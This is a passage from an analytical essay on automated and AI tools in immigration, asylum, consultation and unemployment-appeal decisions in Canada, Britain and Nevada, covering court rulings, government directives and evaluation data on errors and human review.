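| Electronic travel authorisation | Approves some applications outright | Officers | The system, for those approvals |
| Integrity trends analysis tool | Looks for patterns that may indicate fraud | Advanced analytics | An officer |

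According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a 2024 note for the minister, no automated system can refuse an application or recommend refusal. The department also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a recommendation to refuse. This training addresses the risk that an officer who knows the system approves routine cases will be suspicious of the ones it leaves to her.

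Chinook displays data and inserts standard text, so it is not AI in any useful sense. Neither are systems that only apply rules written by officers. The term better fits the tools that use advanced analytics, most clearly the integrity tool, whose algorithms search past applications for patterns linked to fraud and other problems. Chinook displays notes from such tools, so an officer may see their results there. An applicant who is told, accurately, that Chinook is a spreadsheet still does not know whether AI contributed to what the officer read.

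### Haghshenas: an officer decided

The leading early case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused it in March 2022. The officer wrote that the business plan projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and that its revenue figures were speculative. The officer was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada when his permit expired.

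Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on AI in the form of Chinook. He said this was unfair, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

Justice Henry Brown first held that officers owe visa applicants only a low level of procedural fairness, because applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada and have to make their own case. He then found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, although he accepted that it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". Finally, he applied *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 ruling on how courts review official decisions. Under *Vavilov*, a judge examines the record and the reasons and asks whether the decision is justified, transparent and intelligible. Brown held that a decision that meets this test stands whether or not the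 officer used AI, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". He found the officer's doubts about the business plan reasonable and dismissed the case.

The court thus treated Chinook as AI, although the government insists it is not. Pushkar Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description. The mistake makes the ruling broader, since its logic would apply equally to a real AI system. In a 2024 briefing, IRCC objects that judges keep linking Chinook with AI, but also cites *Haghshenas* to support its own position.

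The finding that an officer decided also shows who had the authority to refuse the permit, but not how much the software influenced the officer's conclusion. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice instead asked how far a credit score determined what the lender did. Brown's remark about process fits awkwardly with a complaint of procedural unfairness, since such a complaint is about process.

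### Standard reasons that did not fit

Later applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the tool. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook generated notes too quickly for a proper assessment. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss anything. Within weeks, Justice Sébastien Grammond set aside two study permit refusals. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes consisted largely of standard sentences that appeared to come from Chinook and made no sense given the facts. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not engaged with the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Grammond did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

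The fullest examination of Chinook is in the Federal Court's decision in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the COVID-19 pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's in management at a Canadian university and then start a new business. The officer doubted that she would go home, because her child would travel with her and the course did not seem a logical step in her career. The notes ended with "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

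Justice Michael Battista found the refusal unreasonable. Mehrara's husband was staying in Iran, and the officer had not explained why taking one family member and leaving another weakened her reasons to return. Her study plan described the skills she lacked, how the course would teach them and how she would use them. The officer could reject that account but had to explain why.

Mehrara and her son also argued that Chinook had *fettered* the officer's discretion, meaning it had restricted a judgement that the law left to the officer. They pointed out that the officer had not produced Chinook's manuals and that her affidavit resembled another officer's, and they calculated that she had spent little time on the file. Battista called these concerns speculative. The government disputed the time estimate, and lawyers might have supplied the similar wording.

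They then asked the court to drop the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, for every file processed with Chinook. Battista refused, but he added that applicants should not find the presumption hard to rebut when the evidence is important, because they can point out that the officer's reasons don't mention it. Mehrara won this way, without proving anything about Chinook.

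Finally, Mehrara and her son wanted the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet that the officer had seen. Battista held that none of them was relevant to this case because the working notes were passing thoughts that the final reasons had replaced, the file had no risk indicators, and the rest of the spreadsheet only rearranged information from the database. The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were. Battista nevertheless warned that the department's daily deletion of everything Chinook generates "may not reflect best practice", especially when a file has risk indicators.

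### Rulings and refusals since Mehrara

Later cases have mostly kept the burden on applicants. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reads *Espinoza Cotacahi* as showing that speculation about AI is not enough, and suggests that *Pjetracaj* (2025) may point towards a requirement of "clear evidence". Applicants may have little evidence to offer. In the Federal Court's *Imran Ilyas v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), a man refused a visitor visa relied on identical timestamps and the lack of a named officer to argue that Chinook alone had decided. Standard wording does not necessarily invalidate a refusal either. The court upheld one with fairly generic reasons in *Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025).

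Karas and Asadi reviewed the main cases in July 2026 in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. They conclude that the court has not prohibited such tools or found that using them makes a decision unfair in itself. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error.

Applicants can now see more of the reasons for a refusal. Since 29 July 2025, according to Moving2Canada's *Refusals now include officer decision notes*, IRCC has attached the officer's notes to some types of refusal letter. Haghshenas had complained that his letter came without the notes, and the court told him he should have asked for them. CIC News (2025) reports that the department may still withhold parts of the notes for security, privacy or other reasons, and that applicants must file an access request for the fuller record.

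A refusal reported by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) involved a different kind of AI, generative AI. The department attributed to Dr. Adé, a biomedical researcher, job duties she had never performed or mentioned in her application. In the letter, the department stated that it had used generative AI in the review and that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer asked how anyone could have read the description and believed it matched his client. According to the note for the minister two years earlier, IRCC did not allow generative AI to be used to support decisions on applications.

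### What a court can see in the reasons

The Federal Court's approach works well for errors that appear in the reasons. Dr. Adé could compare the invented duties with her own application, just as Mehrara could compare the officer's doubts with her study plan. Neither comparison requires a judge to understand software, and an applicant can win without knowing whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

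The approach works much less well when the reasons look sound. Suppose 1,000 applications are so evenly balanced that either answer would be reasonable. Officers refuse 500 when they write their own reasons, and 600 when they can insert standard reasons with a click. A court could uphold all 600 refusals, because each is reasonable on its own file. Chinook would have led to 100 more refusals, but no judge looking at one case could detect that, and no applicant could prove that she was one of the 100.

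The officer's reasons also don't show whether the officer reached a conclusion and then chose a template to fit it, or saw the template and settled for it. The working notes might help, but the department deletes them every day. Mehrara's lawyers did not file a motion to obtain the Chinook material because they thought there would be nothing to produce. The applicant therefore has to prove the tool's influence after the government has destroyed much of the evidence. Battista's warning suggests that a judge might hold the deletion against the department in a case with risk indicators. In a dispute over cancelled humanities grants, an American court did examine how the decisions behind an official's signature were made, but it had far more evidence.

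*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara* from Administrative Law Matters, concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about government technology and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. But access requests can recover only what the department keeps, so they would be of little use here without a rule against the daily deletion.

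Winning in court may not settle the matter, because the usual remedy is a new decision by a different officer, who may use the same software. A lawyer quoted by CJME described an Afghan client whose second refusal copied the reasons the court had already rejected. IRCC disputes that automation caused the recent rise in immigration litigation.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system broadly, as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a system that summarises a client's information for an officer as one, even if the officer makes the final decision. Systems that only calculate, or apply a clear legal rule such as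 a minimum age, fall outside the directive.

Before using a covered system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum of 169 points, puts the system in one of four levels. The last column below follows the directive's 2023 text:

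| Level | Score | Expected effect of the decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | People must be able to intervene during the process, and a person must make the final decision |
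| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | Same as Level III |

The version now in force dates from 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments increased transparency, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire's guidance, updated in May 2026, still uses the four levels and bases the extent of human involvement on them.

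The risk score can determine whether the directive requires a human to make the decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and drops to Level II, where it may decide without a human. Departments answer the questions themselves. Under the guidance, a department that does not know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option, which on a risk question gives the system a lower risk score.

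Chinook looks like a tool that assists judgement, since the guide covers systems that present information from several sources to an officer. But the directive applies only to systems developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020, and the department first used Chinook in 2018. Moving it unchanged from Excel to the cloud would not count as a significant modification, but improving its analytical functions would.

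IRCC agreed to assess Chinook anyway, after recommendations from a parliamentary committee. Its February 2024 briefing still gave autumn 2023 as the expected completion date, and its list of technologies describes the assessment as "in progress". According to the same list, triage tools need an assessment only if they make or recommend a decision, a narrower test than the one in the guide.

Even for systems that the directive clearly covers, the human decision it requires may be only the formal kind that the court accepted in *Haghshenas*. The directive requires staff training at the higher impact levels and makes departments monitor results. But its 2023 text does not set a minimum time per file or a minimum share of errors that officers must catch, and it leaves penalties to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government management.

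The public has few other ways to find out what officers do with these tools. In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that they described technical capabilities and efficiency but included little about staff training, uncertainty or officials' discretion.

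## British tools that summarise evidence for officials

British caseworkers now use AI summaries in asylum claims, and other officials use AI to sort the public's comments on proposed policies. Neither kind of tool recommends an outcome, but both affect what officials read closely and what they skip.

### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether asylum seekers may stay as refugees. A caseworker interviews the claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The official who decides the claim must then compare this account with the department's information about conditions in the claimant's country.

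The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool uses a language model to turn the transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat interface that finds and summarises passages from the department's notes on each country. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, the model used in Posner and Saran's simulated appeal. Both write new text rather than only pointing the caseworker to existing passages, as an ordinary search would.

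The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools in four decision-making units:

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
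| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Caseworkers took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it, a saving of 23 minutes, or 32%. They logged these times themselves. In the survey, which received 26 replies, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Six people (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Some caseworkers complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

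In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker received it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show how caseworkers would handle a faulty summary.

The Home Office concluded that ACS had not affected the quality of decisions, but its evidence was weak. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld similar proportions of those made by caseworkers with and without the tool. The department did not publish the sample size or the proportions. None of the caseworkers it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but, like the judge in Loomis, they had no way to verify that.

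The department also found no significant difference in outcomes for claimants of the most common nationality, and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test other groups properly. The samples were small even with all nationalities combined. If half of all claims succeed, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases. If the tool had caused one in twenty claimants to be refused refugee status they would otherwise have received, the comparison would probably not have detected it.

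### What happened after the rollout

Every decision-making unit had the policy search tool by July 2025. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. His inspectors also found that staff had inappropriately used general chatbots, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, in interviews and decision letters.

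The summary tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. The next day the minister, Norris (2026), told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker could read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary.

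Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, equal to about 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group contrasts these figures with the 9% in the pilot. But EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that the group was unsure exactly how the specialists defined a failure. The tool may have got worse, or the specialists may have become stricter.

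Open Rights Group also complains that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so that percentage is based on an assumed total of about 70,000 cases in four months. A random sample of 203 would give about as accurate an estimate of the failure rate for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. The greater problem is that specialists screened every summary in the pilot but no longer do, so faulty ones can now reach caseworkers.

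*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the specialists mark a summary. They score it on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. But a summary fails only if it scores badly for factual consistency or the specialist considers it useless for getting to know the case. A specialist might well consider a summary useless if it omits the central event, but a clear and accurate overview that omits a single decisive detail could still pass.

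Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had written only 10,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers could have reported 1,500. They may have missed the faults, or noticed them and not reported them. The policy search tool has no equivalent programme of checks, and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that its testing had stopped.

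### The legal challenge so far

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published an opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, who concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools were likely to be unlawful. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) starts from a caseworker's duty to examine all material facts when deciding whether a claimant has a "well-founded" fear of persecution. A caseworker who relies on a summary may miss some of those facts.

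According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers also argue that fairness entitles claimants to know that the department uses AI in their case and to see what it produces. They consider this especially important for interview summaries, because claimants are well placed to correct them. An AI summary is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the officer's working notes in *Mehrara*, since the caseworker may read it before forming any reasons.

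No British court appears to have ruled on the tools yet. A claimant would first have to suspect that AI had played a part, and the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants when it has. In court, the department could reply that its caseworkers read everything and treat the summary only as an aid. The British test of meaningful human involvement would also take into account whether the caseworker in that case actually did so.

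The borders inspector may investigate the Home Office's asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that his office asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing inspection topics for the following year. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and promised to publish updated evaluations.

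### Consult and the water review

British ministers often invite public comment before they change a policy, and officials must then analyse thousands of free-text answers. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, this can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation when outside consultants do it. The government built an AI tool, Consult, to sort the answers.

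Officials upload consultation responses, and Consult generates a list of topics for each question. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Consult then maps the topics to individual responses and displays the results on dashboards for officials to explore. People can check whether the list of topics is right and whether each response belongs under the topics the tool gave it.

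The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses between February and April 2025. Its review informed the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Horton (2025) reports in *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that Consult, the government's AI tool, sorted the responses into topics in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours reviewing the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. They must have relied mainly on the topics and a selection of responses.

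The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* describes a test in which Consult's results on a sample closely matched those of human reviewers. Elizabeth Greenberg reports for the news site DIGIT that in this test the tool agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes the tool as at least as accurate and reliable as humans.

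The 83% and 55% are not directly comparable, because the tool had two chances to match somebody and each group had only one. A fairer comparison is possible if both figures refer to the same responses and count only exact matches. Consult could match both groups only where they agreed with each other, so at most 55% of the time. Where they disagreed, the other 45%, it could match only one. It must therefore have matched both at least 83 − 45 = 38% of the time. Then:

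*average agreement with one group = (83% + share where it matched both) ÷ 2*

The result is between 60.5% and 69%. Consult's advantage is smaller than it appears from the published figures, but Consult still agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other.

A tool can achieve high agreement and still miss unusual points. If five responses in every thousand raise an objection that nobody else has thought of, missing all of them lowers agreement by at most half a percentage point.

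### How a summary can decide a case

Suppose an asylum claimant says in her interview that police detained her for two days in 2023 and released her without charge. Twenty pages later in the transcript, answering a question about her brother, she mentions that officers came to his flat last spring and asked where she was. The tool's summary of the interview accurately reports the detention and release but leaves out the visit. A caseworker who relies on the summary reasonably concludes that the police lost interest in the claimant in 2023 and refuses the claim, so the outcome depends on what the tool omitted.

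The policy search tool could cause the same kind of mistake. A country note might state that people can usually escape the local police by moving to another city, except for women without male relatives. If the tool's answer gives only the general rule, a caseworker could wrongly refuse the claim of a woman who has no male relatives. The Home Office says caseworkers need to open the full note, so here too the protection depends on whether they read it.

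In a consultation, a correct classification can hide an important objection. If 40 of the 50,000 people who wrote to the water review had warned that abolishing the regulator on a certain date would leave nobody responsible for inspecting some reservoirs for six months, the tool might have filed their responses under "concerns about the transition", along with 3,000 from people worried about cost and disruption. A minister would see that 3,040 people had such concerns, but might never hear about the reservoirs. Counting responses is a reasonable way to measure how common an opinion is, but a gap in the law matters even if only one person notices it.

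### Why omissions are hard to catch

Caseworkers can catch a false statement in a summary more easily than an omission. If the summary wrongly dates a detention to 2021, a caseworker can search the transcript for the date and find the mistake. Each statement needs its own search, which page references would make quicker. To find an omitted fact, the caseworker would have to read the whole transcript and recognise that, for example, a remark about a brother's flat matters to the claim.

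A caseworker who rereads the whole transcript to look for omissions takes about as long as she would without the tool. In the pilot, caseworkers without summaries spent about 72 minutes on each transcript, and the summaries were supposed to save 23 of those minutes. Illingworth points out that the saving came from time spent reviewing the transcript, which does not fit well with the assurance that caseworkers still read everything.

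An innocent explanation, however, is that a caseworker may read the transcript properly once and use the summary to refresh her memory when she writes the decision. She may also have conducted the interview. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of decision-makers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same official apparently does both. Such a caseworker might remember the visit to the brother's flat, at least if she decides soon after the interview. The Home Office could test this by planting summaries that lack a decisive fact.

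The claimant would notice the omission at once. She can correct the record of her interview, but she never sees the summary.

Spot checks can easily miss a rare objection in a consultation. If officials read a random 500 of the 50,000 responses, they have a 67% chance of missing all 40 that mention the reservoirs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 3,600. At two minutes each, that would take 120 hours, more than five times as long as the experts spent on the whole water review. Officials could improve their chances by reading every response from engineers and other specialists, but only if they can identify them.

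### Backlogs and human error

The government mainly argues that the asylum tools will speed up decisions. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were waiting for an initial decision, and most people seeking asylum waited at least six months, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. Long waits harm people with strong claims, and the state pays to house many of them in the meantime.

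If the savings from the two tools can be added together, they come to an hour per case. For the whole backlog, that is about 90,000 hours, or a year's work for some 55 caseworkers. The department lost 882 decision-makers between April 2024 and May 2025, so keeping more of its staff could free up far more time. It had also cut the backlog to below 50,000 by November 2025, before it introduced the summary tool nationally. Since then, monthly decisions have fallen. Open Rights Group calculates that from April 2026 they were about 42% lower than in the same period a year earlier. The tools may not have caused this fall, but the figures do not show the promised gain in speed.

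The government's second argument is that people are inconsistent and make mistakes too. The two expert groups in the water review agreed only slightly more than half the time. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of asylum decisions met the department's quality standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. They also found that interviewers asked claimants to keep their answers short and failed to explore important facts. If an interviewer cuts a claimant off before she can mention her brother's flat, that evidence is lost before any AI tool is involved.

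Officials' own notes and summaries surely leave things out too. Nobody has published a comparison of their omissions with the tool's, so it is unclear whether a 22% failure rate is better or worse than caseworkers' own. To find out, the specialists could mark human and AI summaries of the same interviews without knowing which was which.

Even if the tool did better than caseworkers on average, its errors might be more uniform. One caseworker may overlook visits to relatives while another notices them. One model following one set of instructions could leave out the same kind of detail in thousands of cases, much as Robodebt repeated a single error. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions, so outsiders cannot check which details the model is supposed to include.

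Tuckett's survey of decision-makers also casts doubt on the assurance that caseworkers will catch what the tool misses. 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only 26% said they regularly met their targets. Staff in that position have little time to reread 50 pages in case the summary left something out.

A refused claimant can usually appeal and tell the tribunal about the visit herself. But Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, and immigration judges have official approval to use a version of Copilot to summarise the evidence. Their instructions forbid using it for analysis. A lawyer who noticed that the refusal letter omitted the visit could raise it at the hearing, but a claimant without a lawyer may not realise that something she mentioned in passing was her strongest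 evidence.

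## Draft rulings for unemployment appeals in Nevada

In Nevada, a Google system drafts the whole ruling on an appeal over unemployment benefits, and an official called a referee checks and signs it. The Home Office's tools, by contrast, summarize the evidence in an asylum claim, and a caseworker writes the decision.

### From hearing to ruling

In a hypothetical case, a hotel cleaner in Las Vegas loses her job after missing three shifts. She applies for unemployment benefits, but the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) refuses because her employer says she missed them without permission. She appeals, and at a video hearing she tells a referee that her manager had agreed by phone to the days off. The manager denies it. The referee has to decide whom to believe, apply Nevada's misconduct rules and issue a written decision within 30 days.

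Referees used to review the hearing, which can last five hours, and write the decision from scratch. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, says the writing took 15 minutes for a very simple case and up to a day for one with several witnesses.

Under the new procedure, Google's system drafts a ruling from the transcript and documents that grants, refuses or modifies the benefit. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues it. If the referee disagrees, they revise it and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

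DETR uses a general language model, rather than a new one trained for this task, with a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software first searches a fixed collection of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions for passages relevant to the case. It then adds them to the model's instructions, and the model writes the ruling. The model is less likely to invent a rule when its instructions include the rule's text. But the search may fetch the wrong rule, perhaps the one for workers who resign, and the model will apply it in equally fluent prose. The collection also doesn't show whether the manager agreed to the cleaner's days off.

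### The contract and the delay

DETR started working with Google in September 2023. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting that year. By mid-2024, DETR was promising much faster rulings. Stanfield said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a ruling took a referee three hours on average and that the AI could produce one within five minutes. A June 2024 state memo, quoted in American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024), described the technology as well established, "albeit with limited prior deployments".

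The state's Board of Examiners (the governor, attorney general and secretary of state) approved the contract in August 2024. Gizmodo reported its value as $1 million, while Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put it at roughly $1.38 million. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that by March 2026 the total price had reached $2.6 million and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that.

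The same report explains why the system was late. The contract required 90% of the system's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. When DETR tried the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. DETR planned to start using the system within weeks.

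Earlier accounts describe the tool as in use well before that. The Nevada Independent's *Here's what the Nevada Legislature is doing to expand, regulate the use* (2025) dates its first use to 2024, and Stanfield told Route Fifty in 2025 that a job that had taken hours "now takes five minutes". Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a 2025 technology award, reports that decisions were already up to 75% faster. The March 2026 account is more credible because in it the director admits a delay that reflects badly on his own project. The earlier results probably came from tests.

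The award entry gives no data for its claimed 75% time reduction, which would shorten a three-hour job to 45 minutes, not five minutes. It also cites timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor oversees state unemployment insurance.

Sewell told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 appeals were left by September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract, so referees had cleared most of the backlog without the tool. But Stanfield later credited the project with clearing the backlog.

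### How much time a proper review leaves

The promised five minutes covered only the AI's drafting, or at most drafting and a very quick check. Stanfield told Route Fifty that the draft would take two minutes and the referee's review three to five. By March 2026, a DETR spokesperson estimated that human review would take 10 to 30 minutes.

Neither figure leaves a referee much time to read the transcript. If people at a hearing speak 150 words a minute and she reads 250, she can read the transcript of a 100-minute hearing in an hour. In thirty minutes she can read 50 minutes of testimony, with no time left for the draft ruling. In three to five minutes she can read 750 to 1,250 words, which might not be enough to finish the draft.

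The table below compares a short review with one in which the referee also reads the whole transcript. The times without AI come from DETR, counting a day as eight hours. The other times assume five minutes for the draft, reviews of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and transcripts that take 10, 60 and 180 minutes to read.

| Appeal | Without AI | Draft and short review | Time saved | Draft, review and full transcript | Time saved |
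|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 15 min | 15 min | none | 25 min | 10 min lost |
| Average | 180 min | 25 min | 155 min | 85 min | 95 min |
| Many witnesses | 480 min | 35 min | 445 min | 215 min | 265 min |

A referee who read carefully would still save about half their time on long and average appeals, though none on the simplest ones. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the savings DETR wants depend on a very cursory review, and she is right about the five-minute promise.

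Recovering the cost would take longer, however. If we also assume that an hour of a referee's time costs the state $50, $2.6 million pays for 52,000 hours. To save that many hours, the tool would have to draft rulings for about 20,000 average appeals if referees review the drafts briefly, or about 33,000 if they read every transcript. The backlog that the state bought the tool to clear had already shrunk to far fewer appeals than either number.

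Stanfield answers that referees don't need to start from nothing, because "they were there" at the hearing. Having been there does help, as it does for asylum caseworkers who conducted the interview themselves, but it helps less after three weeks and forty other hearings.

Under *Section 612.235* of the Nevada Administrative Code, if the examiner who presided over a hearing is unavailable, a colleague may issue the decision only after attending the hearing, listening to the tape or reading the transcript. A colleague who had read only the AI's draft would not qualify. The rule does not cover someone who presided but has since forgotten the details.

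### How many wrong rulings would get through

A tool that only just met the contract's threshold would get one draft in ten wrong. The number of those errors that reach claimants and employers depends on the referees' catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts they find and correct. The next table shows the wrong rulings left per 1,000 appeals, assuming that referees never introduce errors into correct drafts. The 10% error rate comes from the contract, but the other inputs are assumptions because DETR has published neither the catch rate nor the current error rate.

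| Catch rate | 5% of drafts wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 30% | 35 | 70 | 140 |
| 10% | 45 | 90 | 180 |

The 20% column is included because the state's test can understate the tool's error rate. State workers decide whether a test ruling is correct, and they can miss errors just as referees can. If they notice only half the errors, a tool that is wrong 20% of the time will appear to be wrong 10% of the time and pass. Comparing the drafts with the original rulings in old appeals would reduce this problem, but would also count a draft as wrong whenever it corrected a past referee's mistake.

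The score also depends on the mix of test cases. If 80% of the test appeals had failed, a program that refused every appeal would score 80%. A small number of tests also makes the score less precise. Gizmodo reported that DETR ran "dozens" before signing the contract. If a program got 45 out of 50 rulings right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

Referees make mistakes without AI as well, so some of these errors would have happened anyway. For the new procedure to be no worse than the old one:

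*catch rate needed = 1 − (error rate of referees alone ÷ error rate of drafts)*

If referees working alone got 5% of rulings wrong and 10% of the drafts are wrong, referees would have to catch half of the bad drafts to match their old error rate. If they used to get only 2% wrong, they would have to catch 80%. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should use such tools only once they have shown them to be at least as good as a human. Nevada would need to know its referees' error rate to apply that test.

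DETR says that two state workers take part in each case. If each independently caught 60% of the wrong drafts, together they would catch 84%. But a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the draft may check it less carefully.

A mistake the referee misses can be difficult to undo. Once a decision is out, the examiner may generally correct only clerical errors. To fix anything else, the claimant has to appeal to the state's Board of Review. If the case later goes to court, the judge cannot replace the referee's findings of fact, according to Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services. If the draft wrongly states that the cleaner admitted having no permission and the referee signs it, the invented admission becomes a finding of fact that a court may be unable to overturn.

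### Results since the rollout

Lyle (2026) reported in the Nevada Current article *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* that DETR had begun using the technology in appeals by September 2026. DETR does not appear to have published how many drafts the system has produced, how many the referees changed, or how often the Board of Review or a court reversed the result. State senator Dina Neal told fellow legislators that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred.

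DETR should have much of this information already, since its procedure requires an investigation whenever a referee disagrees with a draft. It also told Gizmodo that a committee would check the live system for bias and invented facts every quarter. DETR could start by publishing the number of drafts that referees revise. The number of rulings reversed on further appeal would be more informative, but it would not include claimants who gave up.

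Lyle also reports that legislators had heard of people who were denied benefits and could not reach a human during the appeals process. Senator Edgar Flores did not link these complaints to the drafting tool, and they may concern another part of the system, since a referee still conducts the hearing.

### The agency's case and the objections

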